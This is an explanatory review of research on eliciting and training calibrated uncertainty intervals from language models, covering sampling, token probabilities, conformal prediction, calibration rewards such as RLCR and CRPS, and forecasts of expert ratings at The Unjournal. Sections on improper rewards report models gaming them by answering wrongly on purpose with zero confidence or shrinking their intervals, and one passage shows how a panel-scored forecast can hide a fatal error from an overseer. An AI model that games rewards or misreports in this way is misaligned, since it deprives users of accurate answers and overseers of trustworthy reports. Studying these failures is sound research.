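When Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for 90%, 95% and 99% intervals, coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%. Stronger models adjust their intervals more to the requested level, but not enough. In the news benchmark, three of them gave wider intervals when asked for 95% instead of 80%, but their coverage was further below the requested level at 95% than at 80%.

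Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model has a reasonable belief about the answer but uses only a slice of it each time it responds. The slice holds a fixed share β of the probability, and its position varies at random from one response to the next. The model treats the slice as its whole belief, so its interval leaves out whatever lies outside the slice. If the full belief is calibrated, then

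coverage = β × nominal level

With β = 0.65, coverage would be about 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels. These figures are close to GPT-4o-mini's measured coverage, given that each measurement has a standard error of about 2 points.

The hypothesis also predicts that a model will give different intervals when asked the same question repeatedly. Suppose a model's full belief about a paper's rating is a normal distribution with a 90% interval from 55 to 75. With β = 0.65, one request for a 90% interval might return 54 to 67 and another 63 to 76. Epstein and colleagues prove that you can recover the full belief from such answers. For a 90% interval, you take the 5th percentile of all the lower ends and the 95th percentile of all the upper ends, which gives 55 to 75 in this example. The method works for any β.

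A test would therefore ask several hundred checkable questions, each roughly a hundred times, and combine the responses to each question in this way. If the combined intervals contained the correct answer about 90% of the time, that would strongly support the hypothesis. If a model returned nearly the same narrow range every time, the hypothesis would be wrong for that model. Poor coverage could also mean that the full belief was miscalibrated to begin with. Epstein and colleagues don't report running this test.

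### Sampling many answers

We can ask a model for a single estimate many times, instead of asking for a range, and use the spread of its answers. If a model rates the same paper 100 times, the 5th and 95th percentiles of its ratings form a 90% interval. This takes 100 queries instead of one, which is why Epstein and colleagues described a version of the method but didn't try it.

The interval's width also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the interval shrinks to almost nothing, even if the model has no information about the paper. Epstein and colleagues propose choosing the temperature that gives the best combination of coverage and interval score on a set of questions, but the answers to those questions must be known.

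A more basic problem is that the spread shows only how much the model varies. We can split the error of each answer into two parts:

error = error common to all samples + error of this sample

Only the second part makes the samples differ. Suppose the common error has a standard deviation of 8 points from paper to paper, and the samples for any one paper vary around their centre with a standard deviation of 3 points. The middle 90% of the samples then extends about 5 points either side of the centre and contains the true value for only 46% of papers. Taking a thousand samples instead of a hundred would give a more precise estimate of the samples' standard deviation but would not help estimate that of the common error.

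Two tasks from Leban and colleagues show the method succeeding and failing. In one, the true effect was 0.42, and Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in three separate attempts. Anyone who saw all three would know not to trust any of them. In the other, the true effect was −0.121. Eight leading models made three attempts each, and their estimates were all nearly the same and much too close to zero. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, gave −0.017 with an interval of −0.048 to 0.013. Noisy measurements had weakened the relationship in the data, which misled every model's analysis in the same way. Neither repeating the question nor asking a different company's model would have exposed the error.

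Other methods measure the spread with less computation but have the same limitation. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) describes a small predictor that estimates the spread from a model's internal activations, without generating any samples. Its intervals contained almost exactly the intended share of the model's own samples, rather than of the true values.

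### Reading token probabilities

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer fits in one token, these probabilities form a distribution over answers. Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to answer with a whole number only. They kept the numbers among the 20 most likely first tokens and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. They then added numbers to a set, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passed the nominal level. The interval runs from the smallest number in the set to the largest.

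Suppose the question is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the model gives the exponent 13 a probability of 55%, 12 a probability of 25% and 14 a probability of 12%. These add up to 92%, so the 90% interval is 10¹² to 10¹⁴.

| Nominal level | Coverage when asked for a range | Coverage from token probabilities | Score when asked (lower is better) | Score from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
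| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Coverage improved at every level, but the interval score at the 90% level got worse. The penalty for wider intervals, or for how far the remaining misses fell outside them, outweighed the benefit of having far fewer misses. Coverage also plateaued at about 90%.

This method needs token probabilities, which many companies don't fully provide. Epstein and colleagues could use it on only one of their three commercial models because too few probabilities were available for the other two. Long numbers such as 4,760,000 are also a problem because they take several tokens, and the probabilities for the first token give little information about the rest.

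Reasoning makes the token probabilities harder to interpret. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's confidence before reasoning concerns its chance of solving the question at all, while its confidence afterwards concerns one particular answer. If a model has just written a page of reasoning that ends in "about 10¹³", it may give the token 13 a probability near 100%, however doubtful the earlier steps were. That probability measures how likely the token is to follow the reasoning, rather than how likely the answer is to be right. Averaging the probabilities over many separate reasoning attempts would help, but would take as much computation as sampling.

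None of these signals is reliable by itself. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) compared stated confidence, variation between samples and token probabilities across eight models measuring 14 social science concepts in text, and found all three poorly calibrated.

### Adjusting intervals with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects intervals afterwards, using the model's errors on questions with known answers. It works with intervals from any of the methods above.

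Suppose a model has given 80% intervals for nine papers, and we later learn the average rating that a panel gave each one. For each paper we calculate how far the rating fell outside the interval:

s = the larger of (lower end − rating) and (rating − upper end)

If the rating is inside the interval, s is negative and shows how much room was left at the nearer end.

| Interval | Rating | s |
|---|---|---|
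| 45 to 65 | 52 | −7 |
| 30 to 50 | 45 | −5 |
| 55 to 75 | 71 | −4 |
| 60 to 80 | 81 | 1 |
| 62 to 78 | 59 | 3 |
| 35 to 55 | 31 | 4 |
| 40 to 60 | 66 | 6 |
| 50 to 70 | 79 | 9 |
| 58 to 72 | 84 | 12 |

The model was badly overconfident, since only three of the nine intervals contained the rating. With n known answers, we sort the values of s from smallest to largest and pick the one in position

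k = (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up

Here k = 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth value is 9, so we move both ends of every new interval outwards by 9 points. If the model gives 55 to 75 for a tenth paper, the adjusted interval is 46 to 84. If the eighth value had been negative, the intervals would have narrowed.

The adjustment works because, if the tenth paper is the same kind of case as the other nine, its value of s is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being in the first eight, in which case the adjusted interval contains the rating. This holds whatever the model and the shape of its errors. However, a 99% interval needs at least 99 known answers, because with fewer, k is larger than n and the adjusted interval is unlimited.

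In FermiEval, conformal adjustment brought coverage close to the nominal level for all three commercial models tested. Averaged over those models, it lowered the interval score by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at the 95% level and 59% at the 99% level, where the score penalizes misses most heavily.

Moving every end by the same amount makes little sense when the answers have very different sizes, because a correction that suits salaries would be far too large for a percentage. Hobor and colleagues therefore divided each error by the width of the model's interval before sorting. If the chosen value were 0.95, an interval of 55 to 75 centred on 65 would become 46 to 84, while one of 60 to 70 would become 55.5 to 74.5. The adjustment preserves the intervals' relative widths, and with them any information about which questions were harder. For most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset,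 it raised coverage from below 44% to near 95%.

The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of known answers, so coverage with any one set can differ somewhat from the target. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) applied a related method with a target of 90%, and coverage was usually between about 86% and 93%, depending on how the questions were split.

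The guarantee also requires calibration cases similar to the new ones. In simulations with models that predict the results of actions, *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) found that the coverage of conformal 95% intervals fell to 71% as the new cases became less similar to the calibration cases.

Asking for a range, asking for quantiles, sampling and reading token probabilities all still produce an interval when no answers are known, but nobody can check its coverage. Conformal adjustment can't be used at all, because it requires sorting errors, which can't be calculated without known answers. A conference could calculate errors from panel ratings of earlier papers, as in the example, but the guarantee would then apply to panel ratings rather than quality.

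## Training models with interval scores when answers are known

Conformal adjustment corrects a model's intervals but leaves the model unchanged. A developer with thousands of known answers can instead train the model to describe its uncertainty better. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a program scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write responses like the high-scoring ones.

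### One training step

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to state how confident it was in its answers. At each step, the model reads a question and writes 32 responses. Each response contains reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A program compares each answer with the known one and calculates a reward.

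The training algorithm then subtracts the average reward of the 32 responses from each response's reward. It adjusts the model to make a response slightly more likely if the result is positive and slightly less likely if the result is negative. For example, if four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the results are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The standard version of the algorithm, called GRPO, also divides the results by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Damani and colleagues left out this division because they thought doing so might help the model learn from extreme miscalibration.

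The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so the model learns to guess. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so it gives the model no incentive to indicate when it is guessing.

Damani and colleagues trained one version of the model this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the 20,000 training questions, so the model often had too little information to answer. On test questions with both paragraphs present, it was right 63% of the time but nearly always gave a confidence of at least 90%. Its calibration error was 0.37, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are sorted into ten groups by stated confidence. The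 error would have been the same if the model had given 100% confidence every time.

### Adding a penalty for miscalibration

The alternative that Damani and colleagues proposed is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = c − (q − c)²

A correct answer scores 0.99 if the model is 90% sure and 0.51 if it is 30% sure. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% and −0.09 at 30%.

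It isn't obvious that this is safe, because the model could earn a perfect calibration score by giving an absurd answer and 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues proved that this doesn't pay. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². This increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its real confidence in it.

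The table compares RLCR with the other versions. The unfamiliar sets cover trivia, obscure facts, common sense, graduate-level science and two kinds of mathematics.

| Training on HotpotQA | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six unfamiliar sets | Calibration error, six unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
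| Correctness only, plus a second model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, its calibration error was less than half that of correctness-only training, but stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. When the model gave different answers to the same unfamiliar question in separate attempts, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

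The reward seems to matter more than the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a model will learn what the reward encourages. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models with RLCR on mathematics problems. The models were 0.6, 2.0 and 7.4 percentage points less accurate on mathematics than versions trained for correctness alone, and had calibration errors between 0.20 and 0.28 on other subjects.

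Lee and Lee got better results by also asking for r, the model's confidence in its reasoning. They subtracted a multiple of (q − r)² from the reward for correct answers and a multiple of r² for wrong ones. Calibration errors on other subjects fell to between 0.16 and 0.19, and accuracy on mathematics fell by less than with RLCR. But the extra terms make the reward improper. If both multiples equal λ, the best confidence to state is

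q = p / (1 + λp(1 − p))

This is below p unless the answer is certain to be right or wrong. With λ = 0.5, a model with a 70% chance of being right should report 63%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from generally lower reported confidence, which helps models that are otherwise overconfident.

### When a wrong answer pays better

Many proper scoring rules would give the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened (q if it was right, 1 − q if it was wrong). An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right then has an expected reward of

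0.3 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7 = −0.31

An answer that is certain to be wrong and has a stated confidence of zero earns a reward of 0. The table shows the expected reward for honest reports under three rules.

| Chance of being right | Correctness plus squared error (RLCR) | Correctness plus double the squared error | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
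| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the log score, the model gets a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrongly unless its best answer has at least a 65% chance of being right, and this threshold falls to 50% with double the squared error.

Damani and colleagues showed that a reward is safe if, at every confidence q, the penalty for a correct answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the bonus for being correct. For the squared error, this difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is never more than the bonus of 1. For the log score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite bonus is large enough.

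In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) extended this to rewards whose bonus depends on the stated confidence. Their result gives a simple test for any proper reward. At a confidence of zero, a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR passes because both earn 0. If the squared-error penalty is doubled, the reward fails because the correct answer earns −1 and the wrong one earns 0.

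Bounding a score in this way differs from capping large losses, which makes an interval score improper. Tan and colleagues instead reduced the weight on the log score to about 0.19, so that a deliberately wrong answer improves the model's expected score only when the best available answer has less than a 1 in 203 chance of being right. They suggest removing this remaining incentive by restricting the model's stated confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203.

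Models learn to exploit unsafe rewards in some experiments but not others. In a toy task, Damani and colleagues showed a model up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and asked it to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never correct. With the log score, the model learned to answer −1 with zero confidence almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but never right. With RLCR, it was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the log score still answered 59.5% of questions correctly, while a reward for calibration alone reduced accuracy to zero.

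Tan and colleagues found clearer exploitation on realistic questions. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model trained and tested on HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Plus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Plus double the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
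| Plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Plus log score at a weight of 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

Doubling the squared error reduced accuracy by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, as you would expect if the model gave up mainly where it was unlikely to be right. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. On one set of mathematics problems, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On another, doubling the squared error had hardly any effect, so a developer could test an unsafe reward and not notice the problem.

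A safe reward doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. A hybrid of the squared error and the log score passed the test, but it reduced accuracy on the easier problems in the first mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

### Rewards that lean towards caution or boldness

Proper rewards differ in how much they penalise small departures from an honest report, which matters because a model in training rarely gets its confidence exactly right. Under the hybrid reward, a model that reports a confidence of q receives a reward of q if it is right and q + ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. The table shows how much expected reward the model loses by reporting 50% or 90% when its real chance of being right is 70%.

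| Reward | Loss for saying 50% | Loss for saying 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Hybrid of squared error and log score | 0.047 | 0.130 |

Tan and colleagues designed "Overconfidence-4" to penalise overconfidence less than underconfidence. They trained three small models with eight rewards that differed in how heavily they penalised overconfidence. Heavier penalties generally made the models less overconfident, except for one model that often failed to follow the required format.

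The interval score also encourages caution, because it usually penalizes an interval that is too narrow more than one that is too wide by the same amount. Training on it may therefore produce somewhat wide intervals, although these experiments don't test that.

### Rewarding a set of numbers

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR from one answer to several, so that a model also reports what else might be true. Given a patient's symptoms, for example, a model might answer tuberculosis (40%), pneumonia (30%) and bronchitis (30%). The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. This suits diagnoses, but it gives no credit for being close, which matters when the answers are numbers.

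The CRPS does give credit for closeness. In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each numerical question 12 times and treated the answers as samples from a forecast. They scored the whole set with the sample version of the CRPS, then rewarded each answer by the amount the CRPS would get worse without it.

In their example, the true value is 5 and the model answers 3, 4 and 8. The CRPS of all three is 0.89.

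| Answer | Squared error | CRPS without this answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 9 | 1.25 | 0.36 |

A reward based on squared error would favour 4 and discourage 8, which would teach the model to bunch its answers together. The CRPS reward is the same for 4 and 8, because 8 is the only answer above the true value. The answer 3 earns less because 4 is also below the true value and is closer to it.

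Park and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the speed and memory use of computer programs and three properties of molecules. On all five tasks, the average of the model's answers was more accurate after CRPS training than after training on squared error or ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. For program speed, the rank correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.66 with CRPS, 0.60 with squared error and 0.61 with ordinary fine-tuning. The coverage of 90% intervals differed from 90% by an average of 3 percentage points with CRPS, 42 with squared error and 15 with ordinary fine-tuning.

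However, for all three methods, those coverage figures come from intervals that had already been rescaled using known answers. The model's own answers varied far too little. The next table shows the typical error of the averaged prediction divided by the standard deviation of the model's answers, a ratio that would be about 1 for a calibrated model.

| Training | Solubility | Hydration energy | Affinity for fat |
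|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 5.2 | 8.7 | 3.7 |
| Reward for squared error | 5.6 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| CRPS reward | 3.4 | 7.6 | 6.1 |

With a ratio of 6 and normally distributed errors, intervals meant to contain 90% of the true values would contain only about 22%. CRPS training helped in most cases, but the intervals still needed a further correction to be usable.

One likely reason is that training repeated the same examples. Each training question has a single correct answer, so the best forecast is that answer with no spread. The longest runs used about 77,000 questions, which for the program tasks came from only 6,000 examples. A model that has seen an answer a dozen times can safely be certain of it, and may carry that certainty over to new questions.

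A smaller fault is that the CRPS formula undervalues spread, because its average distance between pairs of answers includes each answer's zero distance from itself. A model that maximised the expected score of 12 answers would leave out the lowest and highest 1/24 of its belief, and its 90% intervals would have 82.5% coverage. This effect is far too small to explain a ratio of 6.

### CRPS against squared error

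A model that can give its whole forecast in one response does not need to be sampled. In *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model reads the code of a program for a graphics chip and predicts how much faster it will run than a reference program. It gives a probability for each of eight ranges of speedup. The reward is 1 if the range it rated most likely is correct, plus a calibration term based on either the CRPS or the squared error of the eight probabilities.

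Khan and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and tested it on 480 programs. They also simulated a search that runs only the programs the model ranks highest, and compared the fastest program the search found with the fastest available.

| Reward | Calibration error | Speed of best program found, as share of best available | Average error in predicted speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
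| Untrained | 0.441 | 82.9% | 0.64 |
| Correctness only | 0.410 | 81.6% | 0.76 |
| Correctness plus CRPS | 0.416 | 81.8% | 0.74 |
| Correctness plus squared error | 0.335 | 84.9% | 0.77 |

The squared error clearly improved calibration, but adding the CRPS made no difference. The differences in the search are too small to trust, because the untrained model's result had a standard deviation of almost 4 points across three runs. All three rewards made the predicted speedup less accurate.

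Khan and colleagues had expected the CRPS to do better because it accounts for the order of the ranges. Its smaller penalties may explain why it didn't. Suppose a model thinks that two neighbouring ranges are equally likely. If it claims to be certain of one, its expected penalty rises by 0.25 under the squared error but by only 0.036 under the CRPS, which averages over seven thresholds. The bonus for the correct range was 1 in both cases, so the CRPS penalised this kind of overconfidence only a seventh as much relative to the bonus, and a fairer comparison would give it more weight.

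### Using the critic as an error estimate

A second model can estimate the uncertainty, so the model giving the answer doesn't have to report it. PPO, another training algorithm, uses a critic, a second model that learns to predict the reward a response will earn. The critic's purpose is to help with training, but Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026), in *From Critic to Confidence*, kept it afterwards. They made the reward depend on the size of the numerical error, so the critic's reward predictions also indicated how large the error was likely to be.

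They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to estimate the carbohydrates in a described meal or the price of a household appliance. Training with a reward equal to minus the error reduced the smaller model's average error on meals from 18.1 to 11.1 grams. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it slightly more, to 10.2 grams, but on meals described in several languages the fine-tuned model's error was 30.0 grams, compared with 23.5 grams for the model trained with the reward. The critic was better than stated confidence or token probabilities at identifying the least accurate predictions, on familiar questions and on the multilingual meals and electronics prices.

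This design avoids deliberately wrong answers because the model is rewarded only for accuracy and the critic can't change the answer. But Dhaliwal and colleagues tested only whether the critic ranked predictions correctly, not whether its error estimates were the right size. Turning an estimate into an interval would also require assuming a distribution for the errors. If they are normally distributed, a 90% interval extends about 2.06 times the expected error on either side of the prediction, so an expected error of 4.9 points around a rating of 65 gives an interval of 55 to 75.

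### Rewarding a stated interval

None of these methods rewards a model for the interval score or WIS of a range it writes in its response. Park and colleagues come closest. For one comparison, they used quantile loss to train a numerical output attached to a language model. That model ranked programs by speed less accurately than the one trained with the CRPS (0.58 against 0.66), but the comparison doesn't cover the quality of its intervals.

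Since the WIS approximates the CRPS, the CRPS results suggest that using the WIS as a reward can improve a language model's numerical predictions. They don't show that the model would learn to write good intervals. CRPS training changed how much the model's answers varied between attempts, but a model whose answers vary by the right amount may still be unable to say how much they vary. RLCR shows that models can learn to state their uncertainty, but only as confidence in one answer.

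Stated intervals would be easier to reward than samples in one respect, because each response has its own interval score. However, dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, would undermine the incentive to be honest. With only two responses to a question, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1, however small the difference in their scores. The model then has the same incentive as in a contest for the best score. An interval of 55.1 to 75 usually beats the honest 55 to 75, so the model learns to keep narrowing its interval until it gives a single point.

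Larger groups of responses weaken this effect but don't remove it. Tan and colleagues also omitted the division. Park and colleagues kept it, which may be another reason their model's answers varied so little.

The developer must also choose a loss for responses without a usable interval. If that loss is zero, the model will learn to leave the interval out, because any interval wider than a single point has a positive loss. On a scale of 0 to 100, a loss slightly above 100 is enough to prevent this, because the model can always limit its loss to 100 by giving the whole scale, and an honest interval does at least as well on average.

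Deliberately bad answers become a problem again if the model gives an interval for the quality of its own work. Suppose it writes a research plan and predicts the rating that a panel will give it, and the reward is a bonus for each rating point minus the interval score. A blank page, certain to be rated 0, has an interval score of 0. A plan with an expected rating of 65 and a standard deviation of 6.1 has an expected interval score of 25, so the bonus must be at least 0.39 per point for the plan to earn more than a blank page. But a bolder plan with an expected rating of 70 and twice the standard deviation has an expected interval score of 50. The safer, worse plan has the higher expected reward unless the bonus is above 5 per point. No fixed bonus is large enough for every pair of plans, because a slightly better plan can be much less predictable.

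The developer can avoid this conflict by rewarding the plan only for its rating and the interval only for its score. Damani and colleagues tried a similar separation for stated confidence. They started from the model trained for correctness and applied the calibration reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.0%, about the same as with RLCR, but the calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

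## Using human ratings as the missing answer

A paper's rating is a matter of opinion, but we can score a model's prediction of the average rating that two named reviewers will give. Naming the reviewers gives the question a definite answer, as naming a source does for the COVID-19 death counts.

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and other social sciences. In *Appendix B — Grant Proposal*, its team proposes asking AI models to predict the mean overall rating that these experts will give a paper, with a 90% interval. The team would also pay experts to predict each other's ratings under a proper scoring rule, which would show how well people do at the same task.

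Besides naming the panel and the date, the question has to specify the scale and how many ratings go into the average. It should also specify whether raters may use AI. If reviewers use chatbots to fill in their forms, the model is predicting another model's ratings, and Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers agree much more with each other than with people.

As in the forecast hubs, the organiser must record the forecasts before the outcomes exist. The Unjournal publishes its evaluations, so a model may have seen them in training. Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025), in *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, therefore planned a second phase using papers whose evaluations weren't yet public. When a rating form offers only a few scores, a model can give a probability for each instead of an interval. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research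 Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT to do this for journal articles.

Expert ratings are expensive. The Unjournal spends about $1,700 on each paper, including $350 to $450 for each of two evaluators. At that price, a thousand papers would cost $1.7 million, so a developer who wants to train a model this way will mostly depend on existing ratings.

### What a forecast of the panel leaves out

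We can split a panel's average rating into three parts:

panel rating = quality + error the raters share + average of their individual errors

A model scored against the panel rating has to predict the reviewers' shared error as well as the paper's quality. Suppose reviewers give elegantly written papers ten points more than they deserve. The best forecast for such a paper is then ten points above its quality, and a model that left out the extra points would score worse. Because coverage is measured against the same ratings, even perfect coverage on ten thousand papers wouldn't reveal the bias.

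The model may even have evidence that the panel's rating will be wrong. Suppose it predicts a rating of about 70, with a standard deviation of 5, so its 90% interval is 62 to 78. It then finds a fatal error in the paper. Reviewers who noticed the error would give the paper about 30, but the model estimates only a 2% chance that the panel will notice it. Its honest 90% interval is now 61 to 78. An overseer who saw only this interval would learn almost nothing about the error, even though the forecast is honest and may be perfectly calibrated.

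An organiser can ask for two intervals, one for the panel's rating and one for the paper's quality, and score only the first. If the model answers 61 to 78 for the panel and 20 to 40 for quality, the overseer knows to look more closely. But the model has no incentive from the score to be honest about quality, so the second interval is only weak evidence of it.

How much the raters' shared error matters depends on the task. If the question is whether readers will enjoy an essay, a panel of those readers supplies the true answer. In AI safety research, the shared error may be what an overseer most needs to know about.

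### How rater noise changes the honest interval

Raters' individual errors make the honest interval wider, as in the NeurIPS example. Suppose a model's belief about a paper's quality has a standard deviation of 6, and individual ratings vary around the quality with a standard deviation of 8. If the raters share no error, the model's forecast for the average of n ratings should have a standard deviation of

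√(6² + 8²/n)

The table shows the resulting intervals, assuming normal distributions. The last column is for a less informed model whose belief about quality has a standard deviation of 9.

| What the interval is for | Honest 90% interval | Expected interval score | Expected score of the less informed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | ±10 | 25 | 37 |
| Mean of four ratings | ±12 | 30 | 41 |
| Mean of two ratings | ±14 | 34 | 44 |
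| One rating | ±16 | 41 | 50 |

Confusing quality with a single rating causes errors in both directions. If the model gives its ±10 interval for quality when asked about one rating, the interval contains the rating only 68% of the time, and the expected score worsens from 41 to 54. Training on single ratings would correct this by teaching the model to answer ±16. But a user who read that answer as an interval for quality would think the model much less certain than it is, since ±16 contains the quality about 99% of the time.

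Noise also makes differences in skill harder to detect. The less informed model's expected score is 50% worse than the other model's when we score against quality, but only 20% worse when we score against one rating. An evaluator therefore needs more papers to tell the two models apart.

An organiser can remove the noise afterwards by estimating its size. If two people rate each paper, the standard deviation of the difference between their ratings, divided by √2, is the standard deviation of one rater's noise. Suppose that is 8, and a model gives an interval of ±16.4 for one rating, which corresponds to a total standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation for quality is then √(10² − 8²) = 6, which gives an interval of ±10. The result is sensitive to errors in the noise estimate, because an estimate of 9 would give ±7 and an estimate of 7 would give ±12. The method also can't remove errors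 that both raters share, because these cancel out in the difference and are missing from the noise estimate.

An organiser who wants to measure coverage on a fixed budget should mostly collect ratings of different papers. If a paper is much worse than the model predicted, both of its ratings will probably fall outside the model's interval, so the second adds little information. One rating for each of 100 papers therefore gives a better estimate of coverage than two ratings for each of 50, though the organiser still needs two ratings for some papers to estimate how noisy the ratings are.

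### Expert and AI ratings at The Unjournal

*Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared The Unjournal's experts with GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025. Usually two experts evaluate each paper, rating it on seven criteria. Each rating is a percentile among serious recent research in the same area and comes with a 90% interval. The model received the paper and the same guidelines in a single prompt. It wrote about 1,000 words on the paper's problems, then gave its own ratings and intervals.

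The table shows results for the overall rating. The 33-paper figures are from *Appendix A — Results*, which compares several models on the papers that Claude Opus 4.6 also rated.

| | 33 papers | All 45 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between two experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Rank correlation between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' mean | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| The same, adjusted for averaging | 0.48 | 0.44 |
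| Average gap between two experts | 11.3 points | 11.0 points |
| Average gap between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' mean | 10.0 points | 10.3 points |

The adjustment is necessary because a mean of several ratings is less noisy than one rating, and so is easier to agree with. If two experts have a correlation of r, the reliability of the mean of k experts is

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

and the adjusted correlation is the raw one multiplied by √(r/R). With r = 0.47 and an average of 1.9 experts per paper, the multiplier is 0.87.

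The gap of 10 points needs a similar correction. If the errors are normal and independent, GPT-5 Pro would differ from a single expert by about 11.4 points on average, while experts differ from each other by 11.3, so the model agreed with an expert about as well as another expert would. But the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between experts runs from 0.11 to 0.72. The papers were also all in social science and chosen for their importance, so the result may not apply to other research.

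GPT-5 Pro's intervals were probably too narrow for predicting the experts' ratings. *Limitations*, a page from an earlier stage of the project, reports that the model's intervals spanned about 10 points, while some experts gave intervals of 20 points and others left the interval blank. In the later study, the experts' intervals often spanned 20 to 40 points, and the model's were still narrower. Klotzbücher and colleagues report agreement and average error but not coverage.

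The average gap gives a rough estimate of coverage. If the model's errors are normally distributed with an average gap of 10 points, a 90% interval for the experts' mean should extend about 21 points either side of the model's rating. An interval spanning 10 points would contain the experts' mean for only about 31% of papers. The estimate is rough because it combines interval widths from the early runs with errors from the later ones.

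The same calculation suggests that some experts were overconfident. An average gap of 11.3 points between experts implies that the noise in one expert's ratings has a standard deviation of about 10 points. A 20-point interval centred on the expert's own rating would then contain the value around which the experts' ratings vary for about 68% of papers, and a 40-point interval would contain it for about 95%.

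This does not prove that GPT-5 Pro was overconfident about the question it was given. The prompt requested an interval for the paper's "true value" rather than the panel's mean, and the interval could contain that value even if both experts' ratings are wrong. Asking for the panel's mean, as The Unjournal plans to do, would make the intervals testable.

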